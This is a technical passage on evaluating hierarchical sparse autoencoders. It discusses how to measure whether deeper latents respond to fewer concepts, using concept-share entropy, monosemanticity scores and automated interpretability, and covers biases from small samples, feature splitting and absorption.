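Children fire on fewer inputs than their parents by construction. Muchane and colleagues used 16 or 64 children per parent. With 16 children and exactly one kept whenever the parent is active, the average child fires on one sixteenth of its parent's inputs. This would be true even if the weights were random, so a lower firing rate at deeper levels is not evidence about the studied model.

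The design might still make a child's direction simpler. In an ordinary SAE, the direction of a "comma" latent also has to contain "punctuation mark" if no general latent supplies it. In the gated design, the child's direction is added to its parent's, so a "corgi" child under "dog" needs to supply only what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The child could therefore be narrower and more atomic, unlike "blue square".

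### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues train a Matryoshka SAE by adding up the errors of its nested reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - (W_{\text{dec}}^{1:m}\,z_{1:m} + b)\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of sizes, such as 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is a standard auxiliary term from ordinary SAE training. With these sizes, the first 1,000 latents take part in all three reconstructions, which favours general concepts. The last 12,000 take part in only one, so they can specialise.

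Bussmann and colleagues either fix the group sizes in advance or draw new ones for each batch. If the sizes are fixed, the groups form natural levels. If they are random, the dictionary has only an order from early to late, so the researcher has to decide where to divide it into levels.

The training loss encourages later latents to be narrower than earlier ones, so finding that they are narrower mainly confirms that training worked. They aren't guaranteed to be narrower, though, because a later latent can fire when no earlier one does.

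Zhao and colleagues object that every larger reconstruction reuses an early latent's direction, including any irrelevant variation it has picked up. They prove, for a simplified linear version, that the total error grows with the number of reconstructions that use the faulty direction. But when they count each faulty direction once, the Matryoshka SAE's error equals the upper limit for their own design. The proof therefore shows that nesting repeats an error, but not that it produces more faulty directions.

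Evidence about depth is more informative when the design favors the opposite result. Latents narrower than those at level 1 would be surprising in a small meta-SAE but not in a gated hierarchy.

### Activations for latents that never receive an input

Measuring how many concepts a latent responds to requires its top-activating examples. In three of the constructions, the researcher can find these easily by running each input through the SAE, or through both SAEs in a code-stacked design, and recording the latent's activation.

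Only the BatchTopK rule requires care. This version of TopK, used by both Levinson and Bussmann and colleagues, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so whether a latent fires on one input depends on the other inputs in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the rule with a fixed threshold, so an input always gets the same code.

A meta-SAE encodes decoder directions, so it can show that level-1 latent 512 uses level-2 latent 7. It does not assign latent 7 an activation on a sentence or an image, so the researcher has to choose a rule for computing one.

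The weighted-sum rule adds up the level-1 activations on an input, each multiplied by the matching entry in that latent's meta-code:

$$a_r(x) = \sum_j z_j(x)\,m_{jr}.$$

This rule follows from the two decoders. The level-1 SAE reconstructs $x$ as a sum of directions $z_j w_j$. Replacing each $w_j$ with its own reconstruction from level 2 gives

$$x \approx \sum_r \Big(\sum_j z_j\,m_{jr}\Big) v_r + \Big(\sum_j z_j\Big) b' + b.$$

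The expression in the first pair of brackets is $a_r(x)$. It is the amount of level-2 direction $r$ in the combined reconstruction.

The direct rule applies the meta-SAE's encoder to the model's activation instead of a decoder direction:

$$a_r(x) = \left[f(V_{\text{enc}}(s\,(x - b) - b'))\right]_r.$$

The factor $s$ rescales the activation. This matters because the encoder was trained on decoder directions, which usually have length 1, while the average activation in Levinson's layer of GPT-2 large has length 133.

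The two rules can rank inputs differently. Suppose a model represents colour on one axis, with blue positive and orange negative, and squareness on another. Level 1 has a "blue square" latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) and an "orange square" latent with direction (−0.8, 0.6). The meta-SAE has latents for blue (1, 0), orange (−1, 0) and square (0, 1), with no offset and two latents active at a time. It reconstructs both level-1 directions exactly, "blue square" as 0.6 blue plus 0.8 square and "orange square" as 0.8 orange plus 0.6 square.

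One image shows a blue square. Another shows a larger blue square beside a small orange one. With $s = 1$, the rules give:

| | One blue square | Large blue square, small orange square |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 code ("blue square", "orange square") | (5, 0) | (10, 5) |
| Model activation minus offset | (3, 4) | (2, 11) |
| "Blue" by weighted sum | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 |
| "Blue" by direct rule | 3 | 2 |
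| "Orange" by weighted sum | 0 | 5 × 0.8 = 4 |
| "Orange" by direct rule | 0 | 0 |

The second image is the stronger example of blue under the weighted sum, but the first is stronger under the direct rule. They differ because the orange square cancels much of the blue in the model's activation, while the weighted sum counts the two colours separately. "Orange" does not fire under the direct rule, even though the image contains an orange square. Also rescaling both activations to length 1 widens the gap, with "blue" falling to 0.6 on the first image and 0.18 on the second.

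The choice of rule also affects how narrow a latent appears. In the GPT-2 experiment, about 40 level-1 latents were active on each input, and each used about four level-2 latents. Under the weighted sum, up to 160 of the 2,304 level-2 latents can be active at once, so their average firing rate could be as high as 7 percent. Under the direct rule, with four active latents per input, the average is 0.17 percent. Level-1 latents fire on about 0.08 percent of inputs on average. Level-2 latents therefore appear up to 85 times as broad as level-1 latents under the weighted sum, but only about twice as broad under the direct rule.

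The weighted sum is the better default because it measures what each level-2 latent contributes to the reconstruction. The direct rule applies the level-2 encoder to model activations, which are unlike its training data. Each model activation mixes dozens of level-1 directions with whatever the level-1 SAE failed to reconstruct.

The weighted sum can make a broad latent appear to respond to only one concept when the level-1 latents activate on different scales. Suppose a "vehicle" latent at level 2 draws equally on "truck" and "jeep" latents at level 1, but the truck latent reaches activations of 20 and the jeep latent only 8. The highest-scoring images may then all show trucks. Dividing each level-1 activation by a high percentile of that latent's activations reduces the problem. Researchers can report results with and without this correction.

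Zhao and colleagues score groups of level-1 latents without computing activations for level-2 latents. They assign each level-1 latent to the level-2 latent with the largest entry in the level-1 latent's meta-code. They then represent each level-1 latent by an activation-weighted average of image embeddings and measure how similar the latents in a group are. This tests whether the groups are coherent, but it does not rank images for each level-2 latent.

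A researcher could also keep the level-2 directions and train a new encoder for them on the model's activations. This gives every latent a proper activation, but the result is an ordinary level-1 SAE whose dictionary comes from a meta-SAE. It therefore tests whether those directions are good, not whether stacking changes what latents respond to.

### Width, L0 and the number of levels

A narrow second level forces level-1 latents to share parts. Levinson used 1,800 level-2 latents for 20,480 at level 1, about 9 percent, and notes that a meta-SAE this small cannot copy individual directions. Leask and colleagues used about 5 percent. But a small dictionary also tends to learn broad concepts, whatever it is trained on. A wider second level reduces that bias but makes it easier to copy level-1 directions. Zhao and colleagues used 50 percent, which leaves an average of two level-1 latents in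 each group.

For a meta-SAE, L0 is the average number of level-2 latents that describe one level-1 latent. If it is 1, the meta-SAE can only sort level-1 latents into groups and cannot split "blue square" into "blue" and "square". A higher L0 reconstructs the level-1 latents' directions better, but each additional level-2 latent tends to contribute less. Leask and colleagues used about four, and Levinson used eight. These numbers are not comparable with the L0 of an ordinary SAE, which counts active latents per input. So before choosing a flat control (a single-level SAE of matching width and L0), the researcher has to apply one of the activation rules and count how many level-2 latents fire per input on real data.

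For a code-stacked SAE, sparsity at both levels is measured in active latents per input, so matching them is simpler. If $k_2$ equals $k_1$, the theorem does not apply, but the second level must then be narrower than the first, or it can copy the first level's code. Reducing $k_2$ as well pushes the second level harder to combine first-level latents, but increases the risk of losing information.

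Testing whether a change continues takes at least three levels, because two give only one comparison. But meta-SAEs soon run out of training data, because each level's latents are the training examples for the next. At the ratio Leask and colleagues used, the third level would have 108 latents and the fourth would have five. Errors can also build up from level to level. Code-stacked SAEs have a code for every input at every level, so only this accumulating error limits their depth.

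Deeper levels may not contain much. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* reports that, on the image model CLIP, hierarchies from all but one type of SAE mostly stopped at two levels. Zhao and colleagues give equations for any number of levels but leave deeper hierarchies to future work.

A workable design for GPT-2 small would use widths of 49,152, 12,288 and 3,072 for levels 1, 2 and 3, with an L0 of four for both meta-SAEs. Each level-2 latent would then help reconstruct 16 level-1 directions on average, and each level-3 latent would help reconstruct 16 level-2 directions. Since the amount of sharing is the same at both steps, it could not by itself explain a difference between them. Leask and colleagues trained eight ordinary SAEs with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304, which include all three widths in this design.

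## How to measure concept concentration from top-activating examples

After computing every latent's activation on every input, a researcher can count the concepts among the inputs that activate each latent most. If the count falls from one level to the next, deeper latents are closer to responding to a single concept. The count doesn't measure whether latents are atomic, because a latent for "blue square" can have the same count as a latent for "blue", or a lower one.

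### From activations to concept shares

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Set aside inputs that played no part in training any of the SAEs.
2. Run these inputs through the model and record the activation of every latent at every level.
3. For each latent, take the N inputs with the highest activations, using the same N at every level.
4. Remove near-duplicates and refill the list from further down the ranking.
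5. Label the concept in each input without knowing which level the list came from.
6. Compute what share of the latent's activation falls on each concept.
7. Summarise the shares as one number per latent, then compare those numbers between levels.

If $a(x)$ is the latent's activation on input $x$, the share of concept $c$ is

$$p_c = \frac{\sum_{x \text{ labelled } c} a(x)}{\sum_{x} a(x)},$$

where both sums run over the N inputs on the list.

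The first step needs a lot of data that resembles the SAEs' training data. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of web text through SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. With 131,000 latents per SAE, an average of 30 percent fired no more than 200 times and 15 percent never fired. On text closer to the training data, only 15 percent fired fewer than 200 times and 1 percent never fired. In an SAE with 16,000 latents, only about 10 percent fired rarely, even on the original text. A wide level therefore runs short of strong examples sooner than a narrow one, which can bias the comparison.

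Near-duplicate examples make a latent look more concentrated on one concept than it is. Suppose a latent fires on both browser cookies and baked cookies, and 17 of its top 20 passages are copies of the same website notice. The latent will look almost single-concept, even if half of the next hundred distinct passages are recipes. For text, a researcher can keep one passage per document and drop any passage that shares most of its words with one already kept. For images, they can drop any image whose embedding is too similar to that of one already kept, using a set threshold.

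The easiest way to keep the labeller blind is to label each input once, before making any lists, and reuse the labels at every level. This works if the dataset already has suitable labels, as ImageNet does for objects in photographs. But an image may show both a dog and a ball, and if the label names only the dog, a "ball" latent will look like a "dog" latent. Where possible, the label should describe the word or image region where the latent fires.

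When the labeller has to see a whole list to notice what its members share, the researcher should mix lists from all levels with lists of random inputs. Otherwise the researcher cannot tell how many of the reported patterns would have turned up by chance. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) included random lists in its study of BERT, an early Google language model. Two annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing which lists were random. Both found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random lists, and they disagreed about another 11.

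### One number per latent

The top-concept share is the largest $p_c$. It is easy to interpret but ignores how the remaining activation is divided, so a latent with a top share of 40 percent might respond to three concepts or to thirty.

Entropy takes every share into account:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

The entropy of the concept shares, $H$, is 0 when all the activation falls on one concept and $\ln n$ when it is spread evenly over $n$ concepts. Its exponential, $e^H$, is the effective number of concepts, which is 1 in the first case and $n$ in the second. The inverse sum of squared shares, $1/\sum_c p_c^2$, has the same values in those two cases but gives less weight to small shares.

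As an invented example, take one latent from level 1 and one from level 2:

| | Level-1 latent | Level-2 latent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept shares | 40% dog, 30% cat, 20% horse, 10% car | 85% dog, 15% cat |
| Top-concept share | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Entropy | 1.28 | 0.42 |
| Effective number of concepts | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Inverse sum of squared shares | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The level-2 latent is more concentrated by every measure, but the measures can differ widely for a latent with many stray concepts. If 80 percent of the activation falls on dogs and the rest is spread evenly over 20 other concepts, the effective number is 3.0, but the inverse sum of squares is only 1.6. The effective number is the better main measure here, because stray concepts are part of what should disappear if the hypothesis is true. The inverse sum of squares is a useful check, since a few wrong labels change it less.

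Short lists make both counts too low. For a latent with the true shares in the first column, the effective number computed from 20 equally weighted examples averages about 3.3 instead of 3.6. It also can't exceed 20, however many concepts the latent responds to.

A researcher should compare the whole distribution of the effective number across levels, or at least its median and the proportion of latents below a threshold such as 1.5, because an average can improve while many latents get worse. For example, Levinson's penalty raised the average description score on GPT-2 large, but only 51.6 percent of the matched latents improved.

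These summaries count every latent equally. In the discussion of Armaan Abraham's post *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, a commenter proposes weighting latents by firing rate. Without weighting, an SAE could score well on average even if a few very active latents mix many features. Both the weighted and unweighted summaries are worth reporting, because the level-2 latents that many level-1 latents share are likely to fire most often.

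### Fixing the labels in advance

Relabeling dogs, cats and horses as "animal" and cars as "vehicle" lowers the effective number from 3.6 to 1.4 for the level-1 latent and from 1.5 to 1.0 for the level-2 latent, though neither latent has changed. Finer labels raise the effective number. If the level-2 latent's dog examples were spread evenly over ten breeds and its cat examples were all of one breed, its effective number would be 10.8.

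The choice of labels can change which of two latents looks more concentrated. A latent split evenly between dogs and cars has an effective number of 2.0 with either the specific or the general labels. A latent with 40 percent dogs, 30 percent cats and 30 percent horses has an effective number of 3.0 with the specific labels and 1.0 with the general ones. A researcher who picks the labels after seeing the results can therefore make either latent look more concentrated. Researchers should choose the main set of labels beforehand, then repeat the analysis with one coarser and one finer set.

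The coarse and fine results are linked, because entropy splits into a part between categories and a part within them:

$$H_{\text{fine}} = H_{\text{coarse}} + \sum_g P_g H_g.$$

Here $P_g$ is the share of category $g$, and $H_g$ is the entropy of the finer concepts inside it. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product. For the level-1 latent, 3.60 is 1.38 (animals and vehicles) times 2.60 (kinds of animal). For the level-2 latent, 1.53 is 1.00 times 1.53.

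The effective number falls by a factor of 2.36 between the two latents. A factor of 1.38 comes from no longer responding to cars, and a factor of 1.70 from covering fewer kinds of animal. Most of the improvement therefore comes from narrowing within one category. The same pattern across a whole level would be only weak evidence that depth separates unrelated concepts.

A taxonomy lets researchers measure concentration without choosing a single granularity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs labelled by species. They took the 16 top-activating images for each latent and found the smallest biological group that contained each pair of images. Kingdoms have depth 1, phyla 2, classes 3, and so on. An average depth of 2 across pairs suggests that the latent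 responds to several classes within one phylum.

However, the average can make a mixture of unrelated concepts look like a broad category. If a latent's top images are eight photographs of one fox species and eight of one mushroom species, 56 of the 120 pairs have depth 7 and the other 64 have depth 0. The average is 3.3, about what a coherent latent for mammals would get, but the spread of depths distinguishes the two.

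### A score that needs no labels

Pach and colleagues also proposed a monosemanticity score that replaces labels with a measure of how similar images are. A separate image encoder turns each image into an embedding, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$. The latent's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, giving $\tilde a_n$. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both activate the latent:

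$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m}.$$

The equation in Pach and colleagues' paper divides by the number of pairs, N(N − 1), instead of by the total weight. They cannot have computed their reported scores this way, because those scores go up to 1.00. Under the printed equation, a latent fully active on only 50 of 50,000 images could score at most about one millionth. Later work, including *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, divides by the total weight.

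Weighting images by activation removes the need to choose N, the number of top images. Pach and colleagues preferred this because some latents are much more specialised than others, so no single N suits them all.

They compared the score with human judgement by showing people the top 16 images for each of two latents and asking which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 questions with three answers each, the majority answer matched the score 79.0 percent of the time. Agreement was 56 percent when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other and exceeded 90 percent when they differed by at least 0.8. Because the question asked partly about similarity, the study shows that the encoder's measure of image similarity tends to agree with people's judgements. It is less informative about whether a set of varied images shows a single concept.

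A latent for a broad concept gets a low score even if it never fires on anything else. Suppose two photographs of the same dog breed, or two of teapots, have a similarity of 0.8, two of different breeds 0.4, and two of unrelated objects 0. A "dog" latent that fires equally on ten breeds and nothing else scores 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44. Another latent has three quarters of its activation on greyhounds and one quarter on teapots. The chance that a weighted pair is of the same kind is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so this latent scores 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.50, which is higher than the dog latent's score even though it mixes two unrelated concepts.

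The score also favors narrow concepts on real images. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien and colleagues treated each class in the ImageNet hierarchy as a perfect latent, active on the members of the class and nothing else. The more specific class scored higher than its parent in 94 percent of pairs. They therefore use the score as a proxy for how specific a latent is, whereas Pach and colleagues use it to measure whether a latent has a single meaning. If the score rises with depth, either property could be the cause.

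Similarity scores also depend on the encoder. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński found an average similarity of 0.52 between images embedded by CLIP and 0.07 between images embedded by DINOv3, an encoder trained without text. A latent that fired at random would therefore score about 0.5 with CLIP and close to zero with DINOv3.

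Pach and colleagues' results show the same offset. The original neurons in the last layer of their CLIP model scored 0.01 on average with DINOv2 embeddings and 0.48 with embeddings from a smaller CLIP model. The latents of an SAE four times as wide as the layer averaged 0.19 and 0.61, respectively. Subtracting the neurons' average from the latents' average, then dividing by 1 minus the neurons' average, gives 0.18 and 0.25, which removes most of the gap between the encoders.

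Using one encoder for every level removes this problem from comparisons between levels, but the result still depends on which images that encoder treats as similar. Grandien and colleagues describe an SAE trained on CLIP whose latents for swimming pools and billiard tables were grouped under a shared latent for "pool". They attribute this to CLIP's training on text, which places images described by the same word close together. A CLIP-based score would then be too high for a latent that activated on both.

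Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs neither labels nor an encoder. For each pair of images that activate a latent, they divide the number of latents active on both images by the number active on at least one, then average over pairs. If each image has ten active latents and they share four, the overlap is 4/16 = 0.25. A latent counts as active only if its activation exceeds its average during training.

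To test the two scores, they trained classifiers on SAE codes, switched off the latents most relevant to each class, and measured how much accuracy fell. With four latents switched off on CLIP, the correlation between an SAE's average score and the fall in accuracy was 0.86 for the overlap score and 0.65 for the embedding-based score. On DINOv3, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.89.

The overlap score depends on L0, the number of active latents. TopK SAEs with 10 active latents scored higher than those with 32 or 64. If overlap is computed from each level's own code, a difference in L0 between levels could look like an effect of depth. Using the level-1 code to measure overlap for latents at every level avoids this.

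Whichever score a researcher uses, the best latent's score is a poor measure of the whole level. For BatchTopK SAEs on CLIP's last layer, Pach and colleagues' highest score rose from 0.78 to 1.00 as the SAE grew from 4 to 64 times the layer's width, while the average fell from 0.19 to 0.13.

### Why a clean top list can mislead

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a BERT neuron's top-activating examples can show a clear pattern in one dataset and a different pattern in another. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora asked about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described people taking things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of pockets and bags. Across four datasets, the neurons in the study had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

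Both annotators found a pattern in the ten top-activating sentences for 20 of 25 neurons and for 27 of 33 random directions in the activation space. Such a pattern was therefore no evidence that a neuron represented anything in particular.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the activations. Sentences from each dataset occupy their own region of the space, and nearby sentences tend to have similar content. The few sentences furthest along any direction are often close together, so they resemble each other whatever the direction represents. The effect may be weaker for SAE latents, which are zero on most inputs, than for BERT's dense neurons. A researcher can easily check this by putting random directions through the same procedure.

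They recommend testing on several datasets. Pooling the datasets and taking a new top ten would often fail, because the highest activations may all come from one dataset. For 62 percent of the combinations of neuron and dataset pair, the top-ten activation values from the two datasets did not overlap, so the pattern in the dataset with lower activations would appear only further down the combined ranking.

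Sampling across the whole activation range can find concepts that the top-activating examples miss. The researcher sorts the inputs on which a latent fires by activation, divides them into ten equal groups, and labels the same number from each group. To estimate each concept's share over the whole range, the researcher weights each group's labels by the group's total activation.

Suppose a latent fires on 10,000 inputs. Its activation averages 10 on 500 of them, all of which show dogs. On the other 9,500, split evenly between dogs, cats, horses and cars, it averages 2. A top list of up to 500 inputs gives an effective number of concepts of 1.0, while the full range gives 3.8, because the weak activations make up 79 percent of the total activation.

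A full-range count can also understate how concentrated a latent is, because some weak activations may be interference from other features. Paulo and colleagues found a related trade-off when a language model wrote descriptions of latents from examples. Descriptions based only on top examples were often specific but missed much of what activated the latent. Descriptions based on random examples from the full range covered more, but sometimes missed the strongest activations. Sampling equally from ten activation groups could make the description too broad to be useful.

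The effective number is therefore best reported for both the top list and the full range. If only the top-list number falls with depth, deeper latents' strongest activations cover fewer concepts, but the latents still respond to as many concepts overall. The commenter on Abraham's post suggests a similar comparison for written descriptions, where a description based on the strongest examples might be "dogs at the park" and one based on weaker examples just "dogs".

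### Detection and fuzzing

A fixed list of labels can miss the property a latent responds to, especially in text. Automated interpretability replaces the list with descriptions written by a language model. Paulo and colleagues showed one model 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each and asked it to describe what they had in common. A second model then used the description to predict where the latent would fire in other passages.

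In detection, the second model sees whole passages and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in each. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with some words marked and judges whether those words activate the latent. Levinson's scores come from a different version, with real and altered examples, so they are not comparable with scores from the marked-word test.

Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. For the unit that fires only on phrases like "don't stop", fuzzing may give the description "stop" a high score because the description identifies the right word. Detection can reveal the error, but only if some of the non-activating passages contain "stop" in other phrases, which random passages rarely do. The commenter on Abraham's post suspects that this is why many latents that respond to a word only in a particular context are described as responding to the word alone, and recommends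 using similar passages on which the latent does not activate.

These non-activating passages are the main thing the tests add to a concentration measure. Concept shares measure what fraction of a latent's activation falls on dogs, but not whether it fires on all dogs or only a few. A poor detection score can reveal that a latent misses many cases its description covers.

A latent can score highly without representing a single concept. Its description can join several concepts with "or", and broad concepts such as punctuation may be easy to describe. Levinson argues that latents that blend unrelated concepts tend to score badly because no coherent description fits them. His scores for "too" count against this, as do those for "let". One latent covering three uses of "let" scored 0.641, while the three latents that replaced it scored 0.646, 0.497 and 0.273.

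Detection scores also depend on the share of test passages that activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues note that a typical latent fires in fewer than 0.01 percent of contexts, while tests usually include a far higher share of activating passages. Suppose a description matches 90 percent of activating passages and 5 percent of the others. It looks accurate on a balanced test, but if the latent fires on 0.01 percent of real passages, fewer than one in 500 matching passages would activate it.

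*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scores detection and fuzzing by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the scoring model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and the ratio of positive to negative examples does not change the expected score. The paper attributes most of the variation in automated interpretability scores to choices in the pipeline, so the researcher should use the same explaining model, scoring model, prompts and sampling rule at every level. The researcher should also report how many latents at each level never fired, because the pipeline that Abraham used leaves them out of the average.

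## Why a latent can look narrower without being more atomic

The effective number of concepts can fall from one level to the next even if no latent has become more atomic. It can fall because deeper latents fire less often, belong to a sparser dictionary, or have lost part of what level 1 recorded.

### Too few examples

A latent that responds equally to 50 concepts has an effective number of 50. If it fires on only 10 of the sampled inputs, the measured number can't exceed 10. It will usually be lower, with an average of 8.9, because some of those inputs are likely to show the same concept.

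The shares in a small sample tend to be more uneven than the true shares, and uneven shares have lower entropy. For a latent that responds to $C$ concepts and has $n$ equally weighted examples, the measured entropy averages roughly

$$H - \frac{C-1}{2n},$$

as long as $n$ is well above $C$. With 50 concepts and 1,000 examples, the effective number comes out at about 49. A latent that responds equally to two concepts needs far fewer examples, and with ten its number averages 1.9. The bias is therefore worst for latents that mix many concepts, which are the ones the measure most needs to identify.

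Unequal activations can also make a latent look narrower than it is. Suppose ten inputs each contain a different concept, and the latent's activation is 10 on one input and 1 on each of the others. The first input accounts for 53 percent of the total activation, and the effective number of concepts is 5.7.

Average firing rates differ widely among the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small. The average rate is L0 divided by width, and L0 changed little while width grew 128-fold. The last column below is for an imaginary latent that responds equally to 50 concepts, fires at the average rate and always has the same activation. The column gives the effective number a researcher would measure, on average, from all the latent's firings in a 20,000-token sample.

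| Width | L0 | Average firing rate | Firings in 20,000 tokens | Measured effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% | 917 | 49 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.4% | 276 | 46 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 0.36% | 71 | 34 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 0.086% | 17 | 14 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.045% | 9 | 8 |

The measured number of concepts falls from 49 to 8, although the latent responds to 50 concepts in every row. Taking only the top 20 examples at every width makes the drop smaller, but the number still falls from 16 to 8 because an average latent in the two widest SAEs has fewer than 20 examples.

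In a stack, this bias makes deeper latents look more atomic if they fire less often. With the widths and L0 of Zhao and colleagues' stacked baseline, the average latent would fire 15 times in 50,000 inputs at level 1 and 10 times at level 2. A latent with 50 concepts would appear to have about 13 concepts at level 1 and 9 at level 2. In a meta-SAE read with the weighted-sum rule, the bias makes latents look less atomic than those at level 1, because they fire more often.

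If a latent fires on fewer than N inputs, inputs with zero activation fill the rest of the list. They don't affect activation-weighted shares, so a list of 50 may hold only ten usable examples. Counting every input equally instead makes the latent look far too broad. If a latent fires on ten images, all of dogs, and images of 40 other things fill the remaining 40 places, equal counting gives an effective number of 32 instead of 1.

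Even with enough examples, the top N examples cover different parts of the activation range for different latents. The top 20 are the strongest 2 percent for a latent that fires 917 times, but all of the examples for one that fires 20 times. If weak activations are less consistent than strong ones, the rarer latent will look more mixed. This works against the small-sample bias, so a researcher can't assume that a low firing rate always makes a latent look narrower.

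The researcher can check for the small-sample bias by adding evaluation data and letting the lists grow. If the effective numbers keep rising, and rise most for the rarest latents, the original lists were too short.

### Splitting without stacking

Widening an SAE can cause feature splitting even without a second level. If two levels differ in width, splitting alone can make the latents at the wider level narrower.

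Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to find out what the extra latents in a wider SAE represent. They inserted a latent from the wider SAE into a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. If the error fell, the latent supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they called it a novel latent. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already had that information, and they called it a reconstruction latent.

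Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classified latents by direction. For the eight GPT-2 SAEs, a latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. For two Gemma 2 2B SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, they lowered the threshold to 0.4.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of these 657 fired on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29 where this latent fired and 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 2.52 and 2.23. Adding all 657 latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10 percent. Random variation between these SAEs explains little of this mismatch, since 94 percent of latents had a close match when both SAEs were the same size.

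Leask and colleagues moved in stages from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of similar ones. Adding and swapping both improved reconstruction on average, and swapping usually lowered L0. In some swaps, several more specific latents replaced a single latent. In others, a latent from the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

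A wider SAE can therefore have narrower latents because general latents have split, simple latents have combined, or the SAE has room for rarer concepts. Latents can become narrower in any of these ways without becoming more atomic.

Adding latents for rare concepts can lower the median effective number even if every existing latent stays the same. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on text embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole passage. The larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones. Suppose an SAE has 100 latents with an effective number of 5, and a wider one keeps them unchanged and adds 300 with an effective number of 1. The median falls from 5 to 1.

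Published stacks usually change width and L0 along with depth. Zhao and colleagues' baseline, for example, reduced both. Reducing width tends to make deeper latents broader, while reducing L0 tends to make them narrower because each active latent has to account for more of the input. Comparing two levels of such a stack therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from depth. If single-level SAEs with the same widths and L0 show the same trend, that suggests the trend comes from width or L0.

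### Holes in general latents

Absorption also makes a general latent look narrower. Unlike in splitting, the general latent remains, but it stops firing on some of the cases it should cover.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that track a word's first letter. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words and recorded its activations on each word. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict the letter from these activations, then looked for the latents that best matched each probe.

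In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". Latent 1085, which represents variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's. But its activation was about five times as high, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

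Chanin and colleagues then switched off latents one at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. For the word "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the SAE had stored in the "short" latent.

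*A is for Absorption* reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. Its measure counts only cases where the general latents don't fire at all and one other latent clearly dominates, so the true rate is probably higher.

Sparsity rewards absorption. Suppose the feature "dog" occurs only together with "animal", their directions $d_{\text{dog}}$ and $d_{\text{animal}}$ are perpendicular with length 1, and both features always have strength 1. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete:

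| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on a dog | Activation on another animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | $d_{\text{animal}} - \delta d_{\text{dog}}$ | $d_{\text{animal}}$ | 1 − δ | 1 |
| Dog | $d_{\text{dog}}$ | $d_{\text{dog}} + \delta d_{\text{animal}}$ | 1 | 0 |

The reconstruction of a dog is

$$(1-\delta)\,d_{\text{animal}} + d_{\text{dog}} + \delta\,d_{\text{animal}} = d_{\text{animal}} + d_{\text{dog}},$$

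which is exact for every δ. The total activation on a dog is 2 − δ. If dogs make up 40 percent of the animals, the average total activation per animal falls from 1.4 without absorption to 1.0 with complete absorption. A penalty on total activation therefore pushes δ towards 1. In many SAEs, decoder directions must have length 1, so complete absorption gives a total of √2 on a dog, but this is still less than 2. In an SAE with the TopK rule, complete absorption frees one of the k places for another latent.

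The hole changes the general latent's concept shares:

| | No absorption | Complete absorption of dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Animal latent's shares | 40% dog, 20% cat, 20% horse, 20% bird | 33% cat, 33% horse, 33% bird |
| Animal latent's effective number | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Dog latent's effective number | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Content of the dog latent's direction | dog | dog and animal |

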